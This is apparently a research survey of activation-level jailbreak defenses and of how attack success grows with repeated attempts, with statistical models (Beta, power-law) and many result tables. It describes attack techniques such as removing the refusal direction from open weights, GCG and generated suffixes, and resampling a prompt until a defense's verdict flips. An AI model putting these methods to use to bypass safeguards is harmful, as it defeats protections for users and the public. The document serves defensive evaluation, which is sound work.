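*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a defense that steers the model only when a detector fires. Over 600 prompts, the defense reduced the success rate of prefix injection, which tries to make the model open its answer agreeably, from 98.2% to 3.3%. The detector almost never fired on harmless tasks, and the defense also withstood an optimized attack. None of these steering results measures how many requests would get through if an attacker kept retrying each one.

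### Training with the direction removed

Yu and colleagues use the refusal direction in the opposite way. Their method, ReFAT, removes it during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so that refusal no longer depends on one component. The loss is

L = −p log P(refusal | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here x is a harmful request and p is how often training removes the direction. Because the model changes as it learns, the algorithm recalculates the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with nothing added or removed.

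ReFAT needs about 50% more forward passes than ordinary refusal training and no extra backward passes. (A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass calculates gradients.) Adversarial training methods that search for a harmful perturbation need about 11 of each per step. The table shows average success rates according to three automated judges, before and after ReFAT:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
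|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 10.4% → 7.6% | 41.1% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 5.2% |
| GCG | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 6.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% |
| Removing the direction | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

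After ordinary refusal training on the same data, GCG and PAIR still succeeded 28.3% and 29.1% of the time on Llama 3, so the improvement does seem to come from removing the refusal direction during training. But with that method, at least 5% of plain harmful requests still succeeded on every model, and on Llama 3 more succeeded than after ordinary refusal training (4.9%).

Some GCG prompts still worked because they led the model to answer in Italian or heavy slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harmless requests they used to calculate the direction were too uniform, and they recommend using more varied ones. They ran the attacks with HarmBench's default settings and did not test many attempts at each request.

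### Latent adversarial training

ReFAT always removes the same kind of component. Latent adversarial training instead searches for a perturbation that does the most damage to each example, then trains the model to behave safely in spite of it. The targeted version comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. An inner optimization looks for a perturbation δ of the activations h that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

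minimize over δ: −log P(ỹ | h + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the perturbation small. An outer optimization then changes the model's weights so that the refusal becomes likely under that same perturbation:

minimize over θ: −log P(y | h + δ)

where θ stands for the weights. The two steps alternate. The researchers perturbed four layers, and only at the tokens of the request, since the harmful answer and the refusal contain different tokens. They combined this with ordinary refusal training and with similar perturbations of the vectors that enter the first layer. Training took about nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, but the finished model costs no more to run. On Llama 3 8B, the success rates were:

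| Attack | No added defense | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for token strings. "Many-shot" means a single prompt contains many examples of a model complying, so that row does not measure repeated attempts. No test in the study allowed many black-box attempts at each request. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

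Sheshadri and colleagues warn that most of the successes the judge flagged were sometimes false, so the true success rates may be lower. But they also jailbroke the Llama 3 version by hand in several ways, including with an ordinary-sounding question about history. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

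Yu and colleagues tested a public Llama 3 model trained this way and found a smaller benefit. PAIR succeeded for 20.7% of requests, compared with 29.9% for the undefended model. The two studies used different requests and judges, which probably explains much of the gap between 3.3% and 20.7%. But the defense also reduced PAIR's success rate by only about a third, compared with nearly two-thirds in the original study. Removing the refusal direction still worked 45.0% of the time, down only slightly from 53.3%.

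A possible reason is that latent adversarial training concentrates refusal in fewer directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found this when they studied an earlier, untargeted version of the method on Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions. When they analyzed the differences between activations for harmful and harmless requests, the top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation after the training, compared with about 54% in the original model.

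The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9% of them, the original model 20.4%, and a model trained with perturbations only at its input vectors 38.1%. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so latent adversarial training may not have made this weakness worse, but it clearly didn't fix it. The experiment covers versions of only one model and an attack that needs access to activations.

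### Activation consistency training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives a jailbreak more opportunities to change the outcome. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) try to settle the matter before the reasoning starts. They pair a plain harmful request with a disguised version. A frozen copy of the model reads the plain request, while the copy under training reads the disguised one. The loss is

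L = Σ |h′(disguised) − h(plain)|²

The sum runs over every layer and the final tokens that both prompts share, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. This method pulls the activations of a disguised request toward those of the plain one, whereas rerouting pushes harmful activations away from their original position. This method therefore relies on the model already refusing the plain request. A second term keeps activations for harmless requests near their original values.

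Each model needed only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless requests. The algorithm stores the activations for the plain requests in advance, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass on a disguised prompt, regardless of how long the model's reasoning would be.

This study did allow many black-box attempts. For each defended model, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter language model as the attacker. The attacker received the target's answers and a harmfulness score for each, but not the target's activations. During testing, it had up to 40 attempts per request, in eight sessions of five rounds. One success was enough, so the adaptive columns below show ASR@40. The comparison method, output consistency training, teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer it gives to the plain request.

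| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, undefended → defended | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, activation consistency | Adaptive, output consistency | Change in MMLU with activation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 4.5% | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 0.0% | 100% | 0% | 30% | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 2.4% | 100% | 14% | 36% | −3.5 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 11.2% | 88% | 33% | 57% | −2.7 points |
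| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 1.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% | −5.8 points |

These are the strongest black-box results for any defense in this group, and they come from a harder test than the others faced. The defense also reduces accuracy more than ReFAT or latent adversarial training does. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma, the adaptive attack succeeded several times more often than fixed jailbreaks. The attacker's prompts also resembled the training data, because most of the disguised requests in that data came from PAIR or a similar process and the attacker started from PAIR-style examples. The test is less informative about other kinds of attack, such as random spelling changes, and its 40 attempts are far fewer than a script can send.

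Shah and colleagues also trained a version against prompt injection, which repeated adaptive attempts defeated much more often. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against the defended Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time. A trained attacker with eight attempts per example succeeded on 59.3% of examples against Qwen3-8B and on nearly all of them against Gemma. Both the extra attempts and the attacker's training contributed to the increase, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

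To find out where the jailbreak defense acts, the researchers replaced each model's reasoning with a chain of thought in which the undefended model decided to comply. All five defended models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output consistency training complied. The defense thus appears to take effect before the reasoning begins.

The defense also depended largely on one direction in activation space. The researchers found this direction by averaging the difference between the defended and original models' activations at the shared tokens. On Qwen3-8B, adding a large multiple of it made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it made the defended model comply with most. The effect was equally clear on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models. A black-box attacker can't subtract the direction, but someone who downloads the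 Qwen weights could do so and remove much of the protection.

### One direction or several

Researchers disagree about how much of refusal a single direction explains. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two challenges to the single-direction account, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and found that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful.

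Results from 2026 conflict on that separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found them closely aligned, at 76% to 97% of the attainable similarity. It also found that the harm direction differs somewhat between ordinary chat and requests that involve software tools. Different models and estimation methods may explain some of the disagreement.

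*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusing because the model lacks knowledge and refusing because a request is unsafe. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, and which one was added affected the reason the model gave.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes the broadest comparison. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice and incomplete questions. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide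 smaller differences between them, but the researchers saw a similar trade-off at lower strengths.

Removing directions gave a different result. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction for a single category reversed 0% to 14% of refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories reversed 81%. On Llama 3 8B, removing a single category's direction reversed 14% to 39%, and removing the averaged direction reversed 70%. The researchers conclude that the categories share a core of features and add specialized ones. This may partly reconcile their findings with those of Arditi and colleagues, who calculated their direction from a mixture of four collections of harmful requests.

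Having several refusal directions is not much of a problem for a defense that steers at run time, because adding one is usually enough to cause a refusal. The difficulty is knowing when to add it. Multiple directions matter more for a defense that trains a model to cope with the loss of one, since an attack can disrupt refusal in ways that training did not simulate. Developers may also be able to spread refusal over more dimensions from the start. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied openings for refusals can do this and weaken attacks that remove a single vector.

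Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to adversarial training in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*. They contend that ReFAT and targeted latent adversarial training expose the model to only one kind of failure at a time, usually direct compliance, while real jailbreaks also work through role-play, code or other languages. Their method learns a set of perturbations at an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes at a later layer. It then maximizes the nuclear norm of these shifts, which grows when the shifts are large and point in different directions. For example, two perturbations that both cause a shift of (3, 0) give a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) give 6. The model then learns to refuse under all the perturbations.

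The team trained all the defenses on the same base models and scored the answers for harmfulness, with lower scores being safer. On Llama 3 8B:

| Test | No added defense | Targeted latent adversarial training | ReFAT | Target-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Translated requests | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Requests disguised as code | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
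| Harmless requests refused | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 19.5% |

The older defenses provided almost no protection against requests disguised as code, including on Qwen and Mistral. Deep-Refusal, which removes refusal directions at random layers and tokens, did no better on Llama 3, scoring 19.1. This is the best evidence here that protection against one way of suppressing refusal may not carry over to others.

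The last row also complicates the earlier claims of low side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and Yu and colleagues reported 97.6% for theirs. Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, whose harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. They also trained the competing defenses themselves, so their versions may not match the originals.

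In another test, training Qwen2.5 7B with 64 dissimilar perturbations protected it as well as training with 512, and better than training with one targeted perturbation. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the perturbations. But the single perturbation also came from a different kind of search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of directions. The main results are average scores over attack prompts and don't measure how often a request succeeds after many attempts.

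## How repeated attempts turn a small failure rate into a large one

Most tests of the defenses described so far gave the attacker one attempt at each request, or a handful. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. All N attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a p of 1%, Nguyen and colleagues put this probability at about 60% after 90 attempts. After 1,000 attempts it exceeds 99.99%.

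The formula holds for a single request, but ASR@N is an average over many requests, and some are far harder to get answered than others. Suppose a defense has an ASR@1 of 1%, close to the 1.2% that Zou and colleagues reported for plain requests to the rerouted Llama 3. If every request has a 1% chance per attempt, ASR@100 is 63%. If instead one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, ASR@1 is still 1%, but ASR@100 is about 10%, and more attempts can't raise it above 10%. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore overstates the risk from repeated attempts whenever requests differ in difficulty, and testing each request only once can't show by how much.

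In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a story succeeded for 32% of 50 requests on Vicuna, an older open-weight model, with one answer per request. Five answers per request raised this to 66%. The figure would have been about 85% if all the requests had been equally difficult.

### Why the hardest requests matter most

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same effect in data from the original Best-of-N experiments, which used 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, N, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all requests shrank much more slowly on most models, roughly following a power law, N^(−b), for some constant b.

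Progress slows because the easy requests are broken first. After a few hundred attempts, most of the unbroken requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success probabilities behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. How an attack scales therefore depends on how many requests are extremely hard, which a test with one attempt per request barely measures.

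Llama 3 8B, without any added defense, was the exception. The attack's average success rate rose faster than a power law allows, because the attack succeeded on every request within its limit on attempts and no group of very hard requests slowed the rise.

### The Beta model

To predict ASR@N, Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities θ of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is

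θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of θ, and therefore ASR@1, is α/(α + β). The parameter α determines how many requests lie close to zero. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply toward zero, and the smaller α is, the more requests are almost impossible to break. The parameter β determines how rare the easy requests are, and a larger β means fewer of them.

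A request with success probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the distribution adds N to the exponent of (1 − θ), which produces another Beta integral:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Substituting this gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

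For large N, the second factor is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). About 40% of those requests stay unbroken after each tenfold increase if α is 0.4, and about 91% if α is 0.04. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows quickly.

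The exact version also gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failed attempts on the same request, which is α/(α + β + j). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance is 9.1% on the first attempt and 0.4% after 100 failures. It falls because 100 failures are evidence that the request was hard from the start, not because the request became harder.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They fit their predictive model to a sample of 100 attempts per request and checked its predictions against the full set. They did this for all 12 combinations of three attacks, two language models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges.

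Putting a request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N can underestimate its chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts. If the sample contains no successes, the estimate is zero for any N. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in a sample of 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

The Beta model avoids this by treating each count as a noisy measurement. If a request succeeded k times in n attempts, the probability of that count is proportional to

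B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

The fit chooses the α and β that make all 159 counts together most probable. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low success rate, which may or may not be zero. For the final prediction, the researchers start from the measured ASR@n and use only α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

If 25% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, for example, about 10% should survive 1,000.

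Across the 12 combinations, this method's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The largest error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini. Some combinations were easy to predict because the attack had succeeded on nearly every request by 1,000 attempts. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical test of whether their counts fit a Beta distribution. The method underestimated the attacker's success more often than it overestimated it.

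Accuracy depends on the number of requests as well as the number of attempts. When the researchers fitted the model to 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. They stress that α and β describe one combination of attack, language model, judge and set of requests. A value of α measured with one attack is weak evidence of how the same defense would hold up against another.

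### Level and slope

In a hypothetical example, an undefended model has α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues also use in a simulation. Defense A only raises β, to 40, and Defense B only lowers α, to 0.04. Both reduce ASR@1 from 9% to 1%, so they would score the same on a test with one attempt per request.

| Attempts per request | No defense | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
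| 1 | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 41% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 73% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 89% | 27% |

Each figure for defense A nearly matches the figure for the undefended model one row higher, so an attacker facing A needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same results. On a log-log graph of unbroken requests against attempts, A shifts the line sideways, while B makes it flatter.

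Under defense B, about 62% of requests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being broken on each attempt, compared with 2% under A. The successes that make up B's 1% come mostly from a small group of requests that remain fairly easy to break.

Jailbreaks succeed on half of all requests after 18 attempts against the undefended model and after 185 against A. Extrapolating the formula to B gives more than 100 million attempts, but this figure is too far beyond the data to trust.

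Real measurements can show the same kind of reversal. With random text changes and the HarmBench judge, the fitted values of Feng and colleagues imply an ASR@1 of about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini. Their measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% for Llama and 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama looked safer on one attempt but was less safe after 1,000. With the other judge, the two models had about the same ASR@1000.

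The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

### How stable the slope is

The Beta model assumes that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never does:

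ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α))

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. With few attempts, this plateau is hard to distinguish from a very small α. The difference matters to a defender because with a small α the attacker still gains something from every tenfold increase in attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) presents a stronger challenge to the Beta model, testing it on up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests. On two small Qwen models, the slope rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, instead of staying constant. Biroli proposes a different distribution, in which the logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a bell curve. It has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the attacker's progress slows less.

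This model, fitted on 100 attempts, predicted the share of unbroken requests at larger numbers of attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the Beta model. It would also explain why the Beta model tends to underestimate the attacker's success. However, most of these experiments added random noise to the vectors that enter the language model, which an attacker with only a chat window can't do. A smaller test that changed the text instead supported the same general structure.

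A small test set can also distort the curve. Once only one request in the set remains unbroken, the average depends on that request alone and falls exponentially, even if a larger set would have contained many harder ones. According to Biroli, this effect explains an exponential speed-up that other researchers had reported at high attempt counts.

The spread of difficulty matters in both models. In Biroli's model, when requests vary widely in difficulty, more of them break early but more survive a very large number of attempts, as with defense B. A defense with the same moderate protection on every request does well in a short test but fails on almost all requests after many attempts.

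### A defense that stopped 99.8% of attempts

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested two text-level defenses on Gemma 2 9B against an attacker who sends the same disguised prompt 100 times. SAGE adds instructions that make the model assess a request before answering it, while LlamaGuard-3 is a separate classifier that screens the request. The test covered 100 HarmBench requests, so each defense faced 10,000 attempts.

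| Defense | Single attempts that failed | Requests broken within 100 attempts | Prediction if all requests were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 | about 21 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 95.6% | 10 | about 99 |

SAGE let through about 23 harmful answers, roughly a twentieth of the 440 or so that LlamaGuard-3 let through. But repeated attempts got harmful answers to 12 requests under SAGE and only 10 under LlamaGuard-3. That difference is too small to rank the defenses, because with so few successes against SAGE, the number of requests they fall on depends largely on chance. In an earlier round, repeating the SAGE test on Gemma changed the number of requests broken from 15 to 8.

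The 99.8% is the share of attempts that produced no harmful answer, for whatever reason, so it is also not a detection rate. SAGE has no separate filter that blocks requests, so all of its refusals come from the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict results beyond 100 attempts using a version of the Beta model that allows for unbreakable requests. For SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, the model estimated that 55% of requests would be broken within 100 attempts, but they had measured 67%. Because the model did not match the data it was fitted to, they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. They blame the assumption of a single Beta distribution, since some of their requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely. Their fitting method, which was simpler than the one Feng and colleagues used, may also have contributed.

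### Errors that accumulate

The number of broken requests depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues graded the answers that got past SAGE by how much usable detail they contained, then counted only the requests that drew at least one answer with specific, practical help. The count fell from 67 of 100 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B. Many of the other answers only restated the task or described it in general terms. The stricter count also depends on an automated grader, so the drop is more informative than the exact figures.

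False alarms accumulate too. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 at random, it will count about 10% of safe requests as broken after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. In practice, errors cluster on certain requests and kinds of answer, so the growth may be slower. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the accuracy of the whole procedure, including how it picks one answer out of many, as well as the judge's accuracy on single answers.

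Two judges can agree on most answers and still produce very different counts of broken requests. Zhang and colleagues scored 310,000 answers with two judges. One checked whether the answer carried out the harmful task, and the other was a safety classifier that tended to react to harmful wording. They agreed on 87.6% of answers. But for one defense on Gemma, the first judge's scores gave 41 requests broken within 100 attempts, and the classifier's gave 99.

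Biroli found a similar gap. On the same answers, a judge called Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample without seeing the judges' labels agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. They also found harm in about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. The estimated risk depended heavily on the judge, but Biroli's model predicted how risk grew with N about equally well under either judge.

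The attempts also have to differ from one another. In part of their early data, Zhang and colleagues had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model set to choose its most probable words, so the 100 attempts amounted to one attempt with tiny numerical differences. The mistake was hard to notice because every stored answer looked normal. After discovering it, they turned on random sampling and repeated the experiments. They now recommend reporting how many distinct answers each request received. A low number can also occur without this mistake, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

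Nguyen and colleagues add that researchers should send the unaltered request as many times as they send disguised versions, to separate the effect of the disguise from that of the extra tries.

### Waiting for a different verdict

An attacker who repeats one fixed prompt relies on the randomness in the model's choice of words. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defense can add to this randomness. SAGE has the model assess the request and answer it in one continuous text, so the model samples the assessment at random, like the rest of the text. If it judges the request harmful 99 times out of 100, the attacker can resend the prompt until it doesn't.

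SelfDefend, another text-level defense, asks a separate model whether the request is harmful. That model always chooses its most probable words, so the same prompt gets the same verdict every time. To compare the two designs, the researchers turned off random sampling in the target model and counted how many of 100 requests still broke within 100 attempts:

| Model | No defense, sampling on → off | SAGE, on → off | SelfDefend, on → off |
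|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Turning off sampling reduced successes against SAGE by a far larger proportion than against the undefended models or SelfDefend. So on the three smaller models, much of the attacker's success against SAGE seems to have come from getting a new verdict on each try. On the 70B model, the difference between the two defenses was within the margin of error. Turning off sampling can also change a model's behavior in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of getting new verdicts.

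Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the screening step from the answer and making its verdict deterministic. They did not measure how much this would slow the system or increase refusals of harmless requests. A deterministic verdict helps only against repeats of the same prompt, because each rewording gets a new verdict. With LlamaGuard-3 protecting Llama 3.1 8B, sending 100 copies of one disguised prompt succeeded for 13 of 100 requests, while sending 100 reworded versions succeeded for 57.

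Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a representation-level defense. A model computes essentially the same activations every time it reads the same prompt, so a defense that reads only those activations should give the same verdict each time. Rerouting also acts while the model writes its answer, when the activations depend on the words sampled so far. Repeating a prompt could therefore produce an answer that rerouting disrupts less, and rewording the prompt changes the activations from the start. Experiments would need to measure how often either leads to a harmful answer, and whether rerouting only lowers the level of risk or also slows its growth over repeated attempts.

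## What high-volume black-box tests found

Two studies have tested rerouted models with 200 or more jailbreak attempts per request. One reports that repeated attempts get past circuit breakers about as well as they get past ordinary models, while in the other almost nothing got through.

### Thousands of random variations

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent each harmful request with small random changes to its text, such as capitalizing some letters, until one version worked. With up to 10,000 versions per request, the attack succeeded for 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

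According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the team ran the attack on each of 159 HarmBench requests until it first succeeded or reached 10,000 attempts. This still gives ASR@N for any N up to the limit, because ASR@N is the share of requests whose first success came by attempt N. But each request contributes at most one success, which makes it hard to tell how easy that request was. A false alarm from the judge also ends the search. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author wrote that a quick manual check of answers from o1-mini, a reasoning model, found very few false alarms. The audit described earlier is a reason for more caution, because Best-of-N fell from first place to last after correction for false alarms.

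Hughes and colleagues found that on most models the success rate roughly follows

−log ASR@N = aN^(−b)

where a sets the level of the curve and b its slope. Schaeffer and colleagues published fitted values of a and b for several models, which give these estimates:

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 0.2% |
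| 100 | 55% | 69% | 44% | 14% |
| 200 | 64% | 76% | 52% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 89% | 67% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 96% | 82% | 55% |

The fits are slightly too high at 10,000 attempts, where the measured rates were 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost the same a, so a test with one attempt per request would give nearly the same rate for both. The difference between their columns comes from the slope.

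There is much less evidence for circuit breakers. In their abstract, Hughes and colleagues call the attack "similarly effective" against open-source defenses like circuit breakers and against reasoning models like o1, but they give no success rate for circuit breakers there. The phrase may also cover a fairly wide range of success rates. In the online discussion, the same author put the success rate on o1-mini at 69.2% after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

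Attacks on the undefended Llama 3 8B succeeded on every request. Feng and colleagues used similar random changes against the newer Llama 3.1 8B, also undefended, and succeeded on 95% of requests with 484 attempts per request. If the attack success rate for a rerouted Llama 3 is close to those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rerouting protects only a small minority of requests from 10,000 attempts.

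### Did circuit breaking change the slope?

In the same discussion, a reader asked whether any defense changes the slope of the curve or only shifts it. The author replied that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit" compared with plain Llama 3, and took this as some evidence that it does more than shift the curve. By contrast, another team had found that adversarial training against many-shot jailbreaks left the slope unchanged.

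Even a modest drop in the slope, b, could greatly increase the number of attempts a persistent attacker needs. If a is 3.6 and a defense lowers b from 0.4 to 0.3, the attacker needs about 4 times as many attempts to break half of the requests and about 19 times as many to break 90%. If the defense instead doubles a and leaves b at 0.4, the attacker needs about 5.7 times as many attempts for either target.

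However, the remark gives no value for either slope. Plain Llama 3 also has no single slope, because its success rate rises faster than any power law, so the result of a comparison depends on the range of attempts chosen.

A defense can also make the curve look flatter without changing its shape. In Biroli's model, the slope grows with the number of attempts, so a defense that makes every request ten times harder only shifts the curve toward more attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the defended model has the slope that the undefended model had after 100. Over the same range of attempts, the defended model's curve would therefore look flatter, even though the defense changed only its level.

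The slope also depends on which quantity is measured. Best-of-N's exponent describes how fast −log ASR@N falls. This quantity is close to the share of unbroken requests when an attack succeeds on most requests, as Feng and colleagues point out, but the two differ widely when successes are rare. Suppose ASR@10 is 1% and ASR@100 is 10%. Then −log ASR@N halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, which is a slope of 0.3. The share of unbroken requests falls only from 99% to 90%, a slope of about 0.04. A strong defense's curve can therefore seem steep by one definition and nearly flat by the other.

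The author's remark is best read as an early observation. In the same reply, the author predicted that classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs would change the slope much more, and said the team planned to study the question next.

### Two hundred generated suffixes

In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) attacked circuit breakers with gibberish suffixes like those GCG produces, but written by a language model. They trained the model on about 5 million examples that had worked against the undefended Llama 2 7B Chat, covering 318 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench collection. The model can write many suffixes for a new request within seconds and needs no gradients from the target. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a request as broken only if two judges agreed.

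The generator jailbroke the undefended Llama 2 on 90% of 100 test requests with 100 suffixes per request, 95% with 200 and 97% with 400. With 200 suffixes per request, an average of about 10 (5%) worked.

The team then applied rerouting to the same Llama 2 model, using the public training code and the main settings from 2024. With 200 suffixes per request, the generator succeeded on none of the 100 test requests. When the team extended the test to all 520 AdvBench requests, it succeeded on 10. For those 10, 65 suffixes worked, 43 of which were not in the generator's training data.

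The test set partly explains the result of 0 out of 100, because it included 56 requests for which an earlier GCG-based search had found no successful attack even on the undefended model. The result is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The full collection was easier for the attacker because the generator had trained on most of its requests.

Rerouting still greatly lowered the success rate. The 65 successes came from 104,000 attempts, or about 0.06%, compared with roughly 5% on the undefended model. The two rates come from different sets of requests, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

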